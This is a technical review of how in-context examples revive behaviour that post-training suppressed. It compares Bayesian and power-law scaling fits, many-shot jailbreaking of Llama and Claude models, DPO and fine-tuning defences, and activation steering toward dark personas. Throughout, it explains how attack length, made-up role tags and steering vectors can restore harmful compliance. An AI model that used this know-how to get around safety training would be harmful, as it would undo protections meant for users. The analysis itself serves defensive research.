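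Such a learner passes the martingale test. Suppose it has a weight of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, so that it predicts heads with probability 0.75, and its decay factor is 0.5. An invented head changes the weights to 2.5 and 0.5, for a prediction of 0.83. An invented tail changes them to 1.5 and 1.5, for a prediction of 0.5. The average is 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75, so there is no drift. But this learner's predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips, which the scaling law assumes has no effect.

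If a model forgets earlier examples, the fitted parameters could badly mislead someone interpreting them. In the worked example, the log odds start at −4.60 and gain 0.439 per shot. Suppose each new shot shrinks the evidence from earlier shots to 88% of its previous value, while the prior stays in place. The total evidence then approaches 0.439/0.12 = 3.66, which is less than the 4.60 needed to reach even odds. The curve levels off at about 0.33, and a fit of the scaling law would give a P+ of about 0.33 although the true value is 0.9. A developer might conclude that training had damaged the model's ability to show the behaviour, when in fact the evidence from the examples fades too fast to outweigh the prior.

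It is unclear how much of this carries over to personas. Even an ideal learner, if it allows for coins that change, has reason to discount old flips when the coin visibly changes, but it has no such reason to discount earlier answers in a prompt where every answer demonstrates the same trait. Gupta and colleagues don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian, only that their predictions largely behave that way.

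*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, complicates that conclusion. It gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with those of a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely. The models' predictions nearly always moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Putting all the flips into a single message also changed the results, most of all for the smaller models. So a K fitted to one prompt format may not hold for another, which matters if a developer tests with one long message and users have long conversations.

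Samanta and colleagues also tested the scaling law's assumption that a model's posterior belief completely determines its prediction. They described four types of film viewer to the models, showed them 50 ratings from one viewer, and asked for the viewer's type and a rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve to match. The posterior in a fitted curve is inferred from a model's answers, so if predictions can fail to match beliefs in this way, the model might not report the same belief if asked.

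### Averaged curves and the end of the window

Arora et al. and Bigelow et al. both fit their formulas to averages over many prompts. In the last example of averaging, the evidence per shot varied between questions, and this turned exponentials into a power law. Variation in the prior distorts the parameters differently.

Suppose the log prior odds are normally distributed across prompts, with the worked example's −4.60 as the mean and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the prompts then have a prior between 0.14% and 7%. The prompts' curves are equally steep but rise at different points, so their average is flatter than any of them. Fitting the law to that average gives a prior of about 5% and a K of about 0.13, although the typical prompt has a prior of 1% and every prompt has a K of 0.2. The fit therefore makes the behaviour look more probable at the start and slower to learn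 than it is.

This affects the crossing point less than the other parameters, because curves that cross early and curves that cross late balance out around 10.5 shots. But for about a third of the prompts, the model crosses before 6 shots or after 15, and an attacker can look for the prompts where it crosses early.

In the extreme case, the model may not update gradually at all. On each prompt, it could jump from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 at a single shot, with the position of the jump varying between prompts according to a logistic distribution centred on 10.5 shots. With the right spread, the average over prompts is exactly the smooth S-curve in the worked example. The fitted prior of 1% would then be the share of prompts on which the model had jumped before seeing any example, so it would describe the set of prompts rather than the model's state on any one of them.

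Bigelow and colleagues mention that their formula fits averages better than raw data, and they compare this with findings that people's individual judgements can be poor even when the average of many is close to optimal. The comparison is apt, and it gives a reason to doubt that the prior is something inside the model, since the average of many people's opinions need not match any one person's. Plots of individual prompts would show whether they behave like the average. If most of them rise gradually, the parameters plausibly describe what happens within a prompt.

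The parameters also hold only over the range of prompt lengths used in the fit. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each curve, where many of the real models got worse. Including it would have lowered the fitted P+, which would then have reflected both how well a model does the demonstrated task and how well it handles a nearly full context window. Without it, P+ is a cleaner measure of task performance, but it applies only to prompts that leave some of the window free.

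## What fine-tuning changes in a suppressed behaviour

Post-training is often seen as shallow, meaning that it makes an unwanted behaviour unlikely without reducing the model's ability to show it, so enough examples in a prompt bring the behaviour back. Under the Bayesian law, this view becomes the hypothesis that post-training lowers the behaviour's prior and doesn't change the law's other parameters. Researchers can test this by fitting the law to a model before and after post-training and comparing the fits. Some problems with interpreting a single fit matter less in this comparison, because an error that distorts both fits equally won't look like a change.

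The table varies one parameter at a time from the main worked example (a prior of 1%, P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.1 and K = 0.2).

| Change | Probability with no examples | Crossing point n* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Prior falls to 0.1% | 0.101 | 15.7 | 0.9 |
| K falls to 0.1 | 0.108 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| P+ falls to 0.3 | 0.102 | 20.9 | 0.3 |

The hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning lowers the prior and leaves K and P+ unchanged. A lower K would only delay the behaviour's return, but a lower P+ would refute the hypothesis, because the behaviour could then never return to its old level. A lower P+ would also weaken the evidence from each shot, so cutting it to 0.3 delays the crossing point as much as halving K does.

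### Fine-tuning on one process out of five

Arora and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on their small synthetic models, which they had pretrained on equal proportions of text from five hidden Markov models. They trained each model further on text from only one of the five, using the same next-symbol objective as in pretraining. The amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ranged from 1% to 100% of the total processed in five passes of pretraining. They then refitted the law for every combination of model size, sequence length and amount of SFT.

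Nothing in this training penalises the other four processes. The model simply stops seeing them, so any suppression comes from neglect.

Small amounts of SFT changed the priors but hardly changed the in-task probabilities, as the hypothesis predicts. Past a certain amount, the prior jumped to the favoured process, and larger models needed more SFT to reach that point. Contrary to the hypothesis, heavy SFT also lowered the in-task probabilities of the other four processes, so the models had lost some of their ability to continue text from those processes.

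The jump is much larger than it would be if the priors reflected only how often the model had seen each process. In that case, as much SFT as pretraining would raise the favoured process's prior from 20% to 60% and lower each of the others to 10%. The log odds against one of the others would rise by only 0.81, which two more shots would offset in the worked example. The models evidently gave recent text far more weight than older text.

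Some of the suddenness comes from the scale of the plot. A prior is a sigmoid of its log odds, so a steady change in log odds can look like a jump in the prior. A plot of priors also hides the differences between small priors, which a forecaster most needs to know. Priors of 10^(−3) and 10^(−6) both look like zero, but in the worked example their crossing points are at about 16 and 31 shots respectively.

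The training settings also limit how far these amounts apply to real post-training. Arora and colleagues used the same learning rate for SFT as for pretraining, 8 × 10^(−4). The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a high one can quickly overwrite what a model has learned. Developers who fine-tune at a lower rate might be able to train for much longer before a model loses a task.

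### The correction about model size

In the November 2024 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues reported that both the priors and the in-task probabilities changed much more slowly in larger models. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) becomes more superficial with scale. If that were true in general, it would be a problem for safety training, because the models people use are far larger than the ones in the paper.

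The comparison was flawed, though, because the models had all trained for the same number of steps and the small ones had not learned the data as well. In the revision of September 2025, Arora and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computation, which allows a small model more steps because each step takes less computation. They found that the apparent effect of size on in-task probabilities came mostly from undertrained small models. That makes sense, since a model that has only partly learned a task needs less change to become unable to do it. The claim that suppression slows with model size remains in one figure caption in the revision, but the text no longer supports it.

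The correction concerns the in-task probabilities. The amount of SFT needed to shift the prior still rises with model size.

The fit errors in the November version also suggest that the old behaviours lasted longer in larger models, because these errors tend to rise as correct answers become rarer. After SFT equal to 10% of pretraining, the scoring-wise law's error was 0.105 for the three-layer model and 0.051 for the sixteen-layer model, whose error reached 0.108 at 50%. But these models trained for equal numbers of steps, so undertraining could explain much of this difference too.

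Even a clean effect of model size would be hard to extrapolate to Llama 3.1 8B. The models that learned in context differ in size by only about a factor of five, and Llama 3.1 8B is about seventy times larger than the largest of them.

### Training against the other processes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) penalises the unwanted text directly. Arora and colleagues paired a preferred sample from the favoured process with a rejected sample from one of the other four. They used between 0.1% and 10% as many examples as in pretraining, a tenth of the range for SFT. DPO minimises this loss:

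loss = −log σ(β·log[p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)] − β·log[p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l)])

Here y_w is the preferred text, y_l is the rejected text, p is the model in training, p_ref is the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between p and p_ref. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If training lowers the log probability of the preferred text by 10 and that of the rejected text by 50, the difference grows by 40 and the loss falls. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the preferred behaviour less likely.

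In the synthetic models, enough DPO lowered the probability of text from the favoured process as well, and the in-context learning curves eventually collapsed, which is why no law fitted them well. Arora and colleagues note that other researchers had already documented this failure of DPO.

In the November version, they also claimed that very little DPO was enough to suppress the other four processes "beyond the ability of ICL [in-context learning] to recover". Larger models needed slightly more DPO, but the difference between sizes was smaller than with SFT. There is no clear trend in the fit errors with model size. At one intermediate amount of DPO, the scoring-wise law's error was 1.2 with three layers, 0.3 with eight, 2.0 with twelve and 0.2 with sixteen.

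If the claim is right, post-training can do more than lower a prior. But a curve that stays flat doesn't show which parameter changed. The models' window holds only about 93 ten-symbol examples, so the behaviour might return in a longer prompt. If the evidence per shot is 0.439, as in the worked example, the prior would have to be about 10^(−18) to put the crossing point beyond 93 shots, which is hard to believe. At 0.1 per shot, a prior of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. The fitted parameters can't settle this, because they come from fits that had already failed.

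The heavier fine-tuning would be a poor defence, because a developer who used it to remove a harmful behaviour would also damage the behaviour that the training was supposed to encourage.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had only pretraining, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has also had Meta's post-training. They fitted the scoring-wise law to both on the datasets they had used for the other real models. In Instruct, the fitted priors were lower for compliance with harmful requests and for the three unwanted personality traits, but the posteriors still approached 1 as examples accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", perhaps because developers use much less computation for it than for pretraining.

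The rising posteriors only weakly support this conclusion. Under the formula, the posterior must rise for any prior above zero as long as P+ is larger than P−, and the tied forms of the law force P+ to be larger. The data can only affect how many shots the rise takes. A posterior near 1 is also compatible with a low ceiling.

The paper's appendix lists P+ and K for both versions. The personality datasets have two values of P+, one for the presence of the trait and one for its absence.

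| Dataset | P+, Base | P+, Instruct | K, Base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| CREAK | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.399 | 0.222 |
| LogiQA | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 1.539 |

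If only the priors had changed, the two P+ columns would match, and so would the two K columns. They differ on every dataset.

On the personality questions, the change in P+ is the opposite of what a safety team would want. Once Instruct has adopted the demonstrated persona, it gives that persona's answer almost every time, while Base levels off at around 0.6. K is lower in Instruct, which looks like slower learning, but K has to be combined with P+ and P− to give the evidence per shot. The appendix doesn't list P−. A rough substitute is to assume that "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, so that P− for one persona's answer is 1 minus the other persona's P+. For Machiavellianism, the smaller of the two possible estimates for Instruct then gives:

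Base: 0.160 × log(0.618/0.391) = 0.07

Instruct: 0.067 × log(1.000/0.008) = 0.32

The same calculation gives an increase from 0.03 to 0.10 for narcissism and from 0.08 to 0.27 for psychopathy. By these estimates, each example provides at least three times as much evidence after instruction tuning, because the two personas then answer so differently.

Such an increase can cancel a large drop in the prior. If the evidence per shot quadruples, the log odds against the trait must also quadruple to keep n* the same. For example, odds of 9 to 1 against the trait would have to become 6,561 to 1 (9^4 to 1). Without numerical values for the fitted priors, we can't tell whether instruction tuning delayed these traits at all. The estimates are also crude, since Base may assign some probability to words other than "Yes" and "No", and its answers got worse as the prompts grew longer.

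### A lower ceiling on the jailbreaking data

P+ fell only on the jailbreaking dataset. Taken at face value, the ceiling for compliance dropped from 0.85 to 0.39, so instruction tuning did more than lower the prior. That would be a real but modest protection, because if attempts are independent, about four at 0.39 give an attacker the same chance of success as one at 0.85.

K also rose. If P− were 0.01 for both versions, the evidence per shot would be 0.07 in Base and 0.13 in Instruct. Read literally, the parameters mean that Instruct learns to comply about twice as fast per example as Base, but its ceiling is less than half as high. Arora and colleagues' claim that tuning did not reduce the "learnability" of harmful behaviour fits the faster learning, but their claim about task knowledge doesn't fit the lower ceiling.

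These numbers are an imperfect measure of compliance with harmful requests, because the dataset scores only the opening words "Here is how". Base's high P+ may show that it is good at repeating a phrase it has just seen many times, rather than at answering harmful requests. Instruct's lower P+ may reflect a preference for other openings, including ones that lead to equally harmful answers. Post-training changes both a model's style and its willingness to comply, and P+ can't separate the two effects.

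The fit is also loose. For Instruct, the scoring-wise law's error on this dataset was roughly ten times its error on the personality questions, and the paper lists no corresponding error for Base. If the curve was still rising near the end of the usable window, the fitted ceiling is an extrapolation, and a lower ceiling can explain the same data as a smaller prior. An average of 0.39 could also come from a model that almost always complies with some requests and almost never with others.

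The appendix contradicts the claim that only the prior changed, but the measurements are too narrow to establish that the ability to comply fell. A better comparison would use a classifier to judge complete answers from both versions, request by request. Publishing the values of ρ+ and P− would also let readers calculate the evidence per shot and the crossing point.

### Safety training and the power law

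Evidence from the power law looks more favourable to the hypothesis. Anil and colleagues fitted their curve, C·n^(−α) + c, to harmful answers at several points during safety training. Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. They call C the intercept, and a higher intercept means the harmful answer is less likely.

Both SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) raised the intercept. Neither reduced the slope. The floor c didn't change significantly either, so the curves gave no sign of a lower ceiling. (One caption in the paper says that the intercept fell, but that must be a slip, because the same caption reports that the harmful answers became less likely.)

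Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically against the attack. They fine-tuned on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the slope barely changed. RL on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family.

After enough SFT, examples of good behaviour in the prompt no longer made that behaviour more likely. A Bayesian learner would respond the same way if training had already pushed its prior for the well-behaved persona close to 1, because the examples could hardly raise the probability further. Harmful examples would still shift the learner towards harmful behaviour, as they did with these models.

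How much protection a higher intercept buys depends on the slope. If the floor is negligible, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target τ is:

n = (C/τ)^(1/α)

When α = 0.5, doubling the intercept C quadruples n, the number of examples the attack needs. When α = 0.1, raising C by just 10% multiplies n by 2.6. Such increases can be enough to protect a model with a short context window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. But they also found that combining the attack with another kind of jailbreak lowered C, which sharply reduces n.

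The Bayesian law predicts a smaller delay for the same training. When P− is negligible and P+ is close to 1, the negative log-likelihood before any example is about −log ρ+, and n* is about −log ρ+ divided by the evidence per shot. Doubling that starting value therefore only doubles n*. If a developer measured the effect of safety training with no examples in the prompt, the two laws could give quite different forecasts, even though both predict that a long enough prompt succeeds.

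The parameters don't correspond exactly, either. On Anil and colleagues' log-log plots, a higher C with the same α and no floor moves the whole curve straight up. A smaller prior in the Bayesian law moves the curve to the right along a linear axis, so the starting plateau lasts longer and the curve looks flatter over the first few shots. The finding that only the intercept changed therefore resembles the hypothesis that only the prior fell, but one doesn't imply the other.

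Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. On 205-shot prompts that asked for help with deception, putting examples of refusals before the attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. The Bayesian law would predict a small effect if the refusals were few, since they would have to outweigh 205 examples of compliance. Adding written warnings before and after the attack cut the success rate to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested whether these warnings worsen the model's performance in ordinary use.

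### Fine-tuning that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including long attacks that ended with an appropriate reply from the model. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, meant to preserve the model's normal abilities. The learning rate was 10^(−6), 800 times lower than Arora and colleagues used for SFT.

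Half of the attacks in the training data used the model's standard role tags, which separate a user's messages from the model's replies, and the other half used made-up tags. A company that hosts a model can strip the standard tags from user input, a defence called input sanitisation, which forces an attacker to invent replacements.

The attacks used up to 48 examples on four datasets, three of harmful requests and one of insults. On the insults and two of the sets of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's slope was zero or slightly positive, so more examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. On the third set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative, at −0.011. The original model's slope on that set was −0.022 when attackers had to use made-up tags.

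The generated answers improved even more clearly. Two other language models judged whether each answer was appropriate. At the longest prompts tested, they approved 54% to 56% of the original model's answers on one set of harmful requests and only 3% to 4% on the insults. After fine-tuning, they approved 98% on the harmful requests and 97% to 100% on the insults. Input sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the original model's harmful answers, but the judges still approved fewer than half of its replies on the insults.

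The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples. It did as well as the original on a task that it could solve only by finding the pattern in the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning affects only the prior. One plausible explanation is that the training gave the model another way to interpret the examples. Before fine-tuning, a long run of harmful answers would have been strong evidence that the model should comply. Afterwards, the same run could just as easily be part of an attack that ends in a refusal. If both interpretations predict the run equally well, its length can't help the model choose between them. The two-task law can't represent this case because it uses the same probabilities for the examples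 in the prompt and for the model's own answer.

A smaller prior alone can also flatten the slope. The table shows two Bayesian curves that differ only in the prior. Both have P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.001 and evidence of 0.15 per shot.

| n | Probability of the behaviour, prior 1% | Probability of the behaviour, prior 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 24 | 24% | 0.10% |
| 48 | 84% | 0.11% |
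| 96 | 90% | 14% |
| 144 | 90% | 90% |

In a test that stopped at 48 shots, the smaller prior would appear to have eliminated the effect of the examples, although the behaviour takes over at about 107 shots. The slightly positive slope that Ackerman and Panickssery found on one set would still need another explanation, because neither curve in the table ever falls.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from that of Anil and colleagues because their training data included attacks with made-up tags. They report that without those attacks, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on prompts with up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 49 harmful requests or 8 to 65 insults, and none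 of their tests were longer than the longest training attacks.

They acknowledge that the model's window of 8,192 tokens is small and that the curve might start to fall in longer prompts. They consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope in much longer attacks on larger models, and they suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it appeared. But Anil and colleagues attacked models without this kind of fine-tuning, so the constant slope they found is weak evidence that a flattened curve stays flat.

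On the set where the slope remained negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would start at about 256 examples, four times as many as fit in the context window. Repeating the experiment on a model with a longer window would test that forecast and show whether the three flat curves stay flat or begin to slope after a longer initial plateau.

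## Predicting the crossing point when evidence is discounted

Whether a flattened curve stays flat in a longer prompt depends on how much each further example adds. In the Bayesian scaling law, every shot adds the same amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues use a formula in which later shots can add less than earlier ones, and they call it a belief dynamics model:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−d)

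Here b is the log prior odds of the demonstrated task, and γ is the evidence from the first shot. The discount exponent d sets how quickly the evidence added by each later shot shrinks. If d is 0, every shot adds γ, as in the scaling law. If d is 0.5, the total evidence grows with the square root of n, so the hundredth shot adds only about a twentieth as much as the first. The term a·m is the effect of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal state. Without steering, m is zero.

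The sigmoid function again turns log odds into a probability, with the ceiling at 1 and the lower plateau at 0. The log odds are zero at the crossing point, so:

γ·n*^(1−d) = −(a·m + b)

n*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−d))

The formula works only while a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the demonstrated task is already the more likely one before the first example, and the formula can still give a plausible but wrong answer. When d = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2, and squaring removes the minus sign. Anyone repeating the work should also use the signs given here, because an earlier equation in the paper has minus signs that, with the usual sigmoid, would make the behaviour less likely as examples accumulate.

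### How much delay a smaller prior buys

With γ = 1, d = 0.5 and no steering, a prior of 1% gives b = −4.6, so n* is 4.6², or about 21 shots. Cutting the prior odds tenfold lowers b to −6.9 and raises n* to about 48. If evidence grew linearly with the number of shots, each tenfold cut would add the same number of shots, whatever the starting prior.

The table extends the comparison to smaller priors. Each column uses a value of γ that puts the first crossing point at 21 shots.

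| Prior | b | n*, d = 0 | n*, d = 0.5 | n*, d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 32 | 48 | 107 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 42 | 85 | 339 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 53 | 132 | 827 |

Suppression that only lowers the prior therefore protects a model better than the linear law predicts. Keeping n* above 100 shots requires a prior of about 1 in 3 billion in the linear column, but only about 1 in 22,000 in the d = 0.5 column. Ordinary training could conceivably produce a prior of about 1 in 22,000.

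The protection still runs out as context windows grow. With γ = 1 and d = 0.5, keeping n* above 10,000 shots would require b to be below −100, which corresponds to a prior of about 1 in 10^43. For any d below 1, the total evidence grows without limit, so in this model a long enough prompt always brings the behaviour back.

A smaller prior also makes the change more gradual, which it doesn't do under linear evidence. In the d = 0.5 column, the probability of the behaviour rises from 10% to 90% between about 6 and 46 shots with a prior of 1%, and between about 22 and 83 shots with a prior of 0.1%. A developer who tests prompts of moderate length would have a better chance of noticing the start of a more gradual change.

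The discount also magnifies the effect of changes in γ. At d = 0.5, n* is inversely proportional to γ², so doubling γ cuts n* to a quarter. The crossing point depends on b and γ only through their ratio, so training that makes each example more informative can still cancel a large cut in the prior, as the comparison of Llama's Base and Instruct versions suggested.

### Where the discount comes from

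Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence by multiplying it by n^(−d), where n is the number of examples in the prompt, because earlier work, including that of Anil and colleagues, had found power laws in in-context learning. The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. In the likelihood they start from, each example whose label contradicts a task lowers that task's log likelihood by a fixed amount. If all n examples demonstrate a persona, that persona incurs no reduction and its competitor's log likelihood falls in proportion to n, so without the discount the log odds in favour of the persona would grow linearly with n.

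They took the idea from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which has several of the same authors but studies training rather than prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks, such as predicting the colours of balls drawn from one of many urns. A transformer can memorise the urns in its training data or learn a general method that works for any urn. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as an update between these two strategies. The general method starts with the larger prior because it is simpler, and memorising gains weight during training because it predicts the training data better.

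An ideal learner would use all the evidence in each training step. Real networks learn more slowly, and their loss falls as a power of the amount of data. To allow for this, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the number of training steps, N, with a smaller effective number, γN^(1−α). Their formula for when memorising takes over has the same form as the one for n*, but with a difference in complexity in place of the log prior odds. With only three fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on a regression task.

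Bigelow and colleagues carried the argument over from training steps to shots. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of the nth example exceeds its floor by A/n^d, so that d is the slope of the power law. Adding up this excess over n examples gives approximately:

A·n^(1−d)/(1−d)

An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to n. Dividing the sum by n gives the discount, n^(−d), times a constant that is absorbed into γ.

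The result isn't quite consistent with the assumption behind it, because a sigmoid in n^(1−d) approaches its ceiling faster than any power law. It would follow a power law at large n only if the log odds grew with the logarithm of n.

The growth rule matters to someone trying to suppress a behaviour. If the log odds grew as b + log n, a tenfold cut in the prior odds would multiply n* by ten, from about 100 shots to about 1,000. Depending on the rule, the same cut can therefore add a fixed number of shots, roughly double the count or multiply it by ten, and no one has derived the rule from first principles.

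Some discount would be reasonable even for an ideal learner. Two statements that express the same callous attitude provide less than twice the evidence of one, because the second partly repeats the first. Forgetting and averaging over varied prompts can also flatten a curve. A fitted d doesn't show which of these caused the flattening, so it's safest to treat d as an empirical correction, justified only by how well it fits the data.

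### Steering as a change of prior

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, called activations. To build a steering vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues recorded the activations at one layer for questions followed by the persona's answer and for questions followed by the opposite answer. They averaged the activations in each set and took the difference between the two averages as the vector. They then added m times this vector to the activations at that layer. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

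The a·m term rests on the assumption that activations represent the persona linearly, so that a weighted sum of them gives the persona's log odds. If v is the list of activations, w the weights and s the steering vector, then adding m·s changes the sum like this:

w·(v + m·s) = w·v + m·(w·s)

The added part doesn't depend on v, so it is the same for every prompt. The coefficient a equals w·s. A prior also adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever examples follow, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior.

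*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some independent support for the linear term. In its simplified mathematical model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the steering strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The log odds between any two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", therefore change linearly with steering strength.

Suppose a = 2.3 in the example with a prior of 1%. Steering with m = −1 then has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the prior odds, and n* rises from 21 shots to 48. With m = 1, n* falls from 21 shots to 5.

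Steering is useful here because it should change only the prior, whereas post-training may change the prior, the ceiling and the evidence per shot together. Curves measured at several steering strengths show what would happen if a developer could lower the prior alone. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker with access to a model's weights, who could add a steering vector to reverse a cut in the prior and would then need a much shorter prompt.

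Steering may not act as a prior, though. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the answer a model gives now from the amount of new evidence needed to change it. They showed models a record of coin flips and used a steering vector to make them give the answer that a different record would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new flips undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, whose architecture replaces most of its attention layers, the change persisted.

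If steering only changed the prior, the steered and unsteered models should have stayed a fixed distance apart in log odds after the same new examples. This prediction holds for a choice between two tasks. A coin's bias can take any value, so even an ideal learner's prior has less influence as flips accumulate, and coin flips are therefore only loosely comparable to personas. The comparison is still a good reason not to judge a steered model only by its answers to short prompts.

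When Bigelow and colleagues rescaled their steering vectors to the same length, vectors computed from prompts containing several examples had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question. If examples and steering move the same belief, the vectors from longer prompts should work at least as well. The researchers call this result counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained.

### The persona experiments

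The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three sets test for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two test for moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, views that aren't necessarily harmful but that post-training also suppresses. In each set, the persona answers "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by repeating one word.

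For each set, Bigelow and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and 29 steering strengths, from −3 to 3. They fitted the formula to all 725 resulting average probabilities using the same four parameters (a, b, γ and d). The model adopts these personas fairly quickly, so many of the averages lie on the plateau near 1. The researchers adjusted the weights to keep these long prompts from dominating the fit.

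They repeated the work on three more models and two other kinds of task. One used traits that a model is already fairly likely to show, such as an interest in science or music. The other was the financial news task with swapped sentiment labels, where the vector steers between the ordinary and swapped labels. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements on data not used in the fit.

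| Test | Probabilities | Crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | not given |
| Higher-prior traits | 0.87 | not given |
| Swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

Positive steering shifted the in-context learning curves left, and negative steering shifted them right, as the formula predicts. At a fixed prompt length, the probability followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength m varied. With long prompts, it stayed near 1 at every steering strength in this range.

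The formula fit worst for traits with higher priors, where Bigelow and colleagues note that the probability sometimes rises more sharply or levels off earlier than the formula allows. The 70-billion-parameter Llama began to match a persona after only a few examples, fewer than the smaller models often needed. One model is not enough to establish a trend with size, but this result does not suggest that larger models are harder to shift.

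A high correlation can hide some kinds of error. If every predicted crossing point were twice the observed one, the correlation would be 1, but a developer relying on the forecasts would think the model twice as resistant as it was. The typical error, measured in shots, would be more informative. Bigelow and colleagues also don't compare the formula with linear evidence or a power law on the same data, so the results show that discounted evidence fits well, but not how much the discount contributes to the fit.

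### What kind of forecast this is

Bigelow and colleagues divided the data into ten parts by steering strength. They held out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the curves at the missing strengths. Every fit included prompts of up to 128 shots at the other strengths. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test that predicts the results for long prompts using only the short ones.

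The results show that complete curves measured at some steering strengths can predict the curve at another strength. In most of the ten parts, the missing strengths lie between measured ones. The formula has to extrapolate only at the two ends of the range, and there it extrapolates to new strengths, not to longer prompts. This is useful, but a safety team would most want to predict from a few dozen short prompts when a persona will take over in a long one.

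That forecast would be harder, largely because of d. The three curves below have almost the same probabilities up to eight shots.

| | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| b | −8.8 | −9.2 | −10.3 |
| Probability at n = 0 | 0.016% | 0.010% | 0.003% |
| n = 1 | 0.027% | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| n = 4 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| n = 8 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| n = 32 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
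| Crossing point n* | 51 | 85 | 198 |

Realistic measurements on short prompts would not distinguish these curves, yet one crosses almost four times as late as another. A forecaster would need to get d from another source.

Steering might provide it, because a positive m moves the crossing point into short prompts, where measuring the whole curve takes little compute. If a, γ and d stay the same at every steering strength, a developer could estimate them from the steered curves, then set m to zero to forecast the ordinary model's crossing point. This could be tested on the existing data by fitting the formula to short prompts at positive strengths and predicting the results for long prompts at zero and negative strengths.

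The forecast would still lack a direct check on the prior. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which revisits the persona setting, points out that a pretrained model has no known prior over personas to compare with. It measures the belief from the model's hidden states instead of its yes-or-no answers. If both methods gave the same curve, that would be further evidence that b describes something in the model and isn't just a convenient constant.

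### Where the formula fails

The effect of steering is linear only over a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues increased the steering strength to 5 or 10 in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 0.5, which is chance for these questions. This happened even with very long prompts that would normally have put the probability near 1.

The formula's predictions are badly wrong for strong negative steering. It predicts that steering harder against a persona always makes the persona's answer less likely, but in practice the probability eventually rises back to one half. At that point, the model has probably stopped answering the question meaningfully rather than adopted the persona, but a score based on "Yes" and "No" can't distinguish the two. The breakdown occurs at different steering strengths for different personas, and in Llama 3.1 8B it took the strongest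 steering for narcissism.

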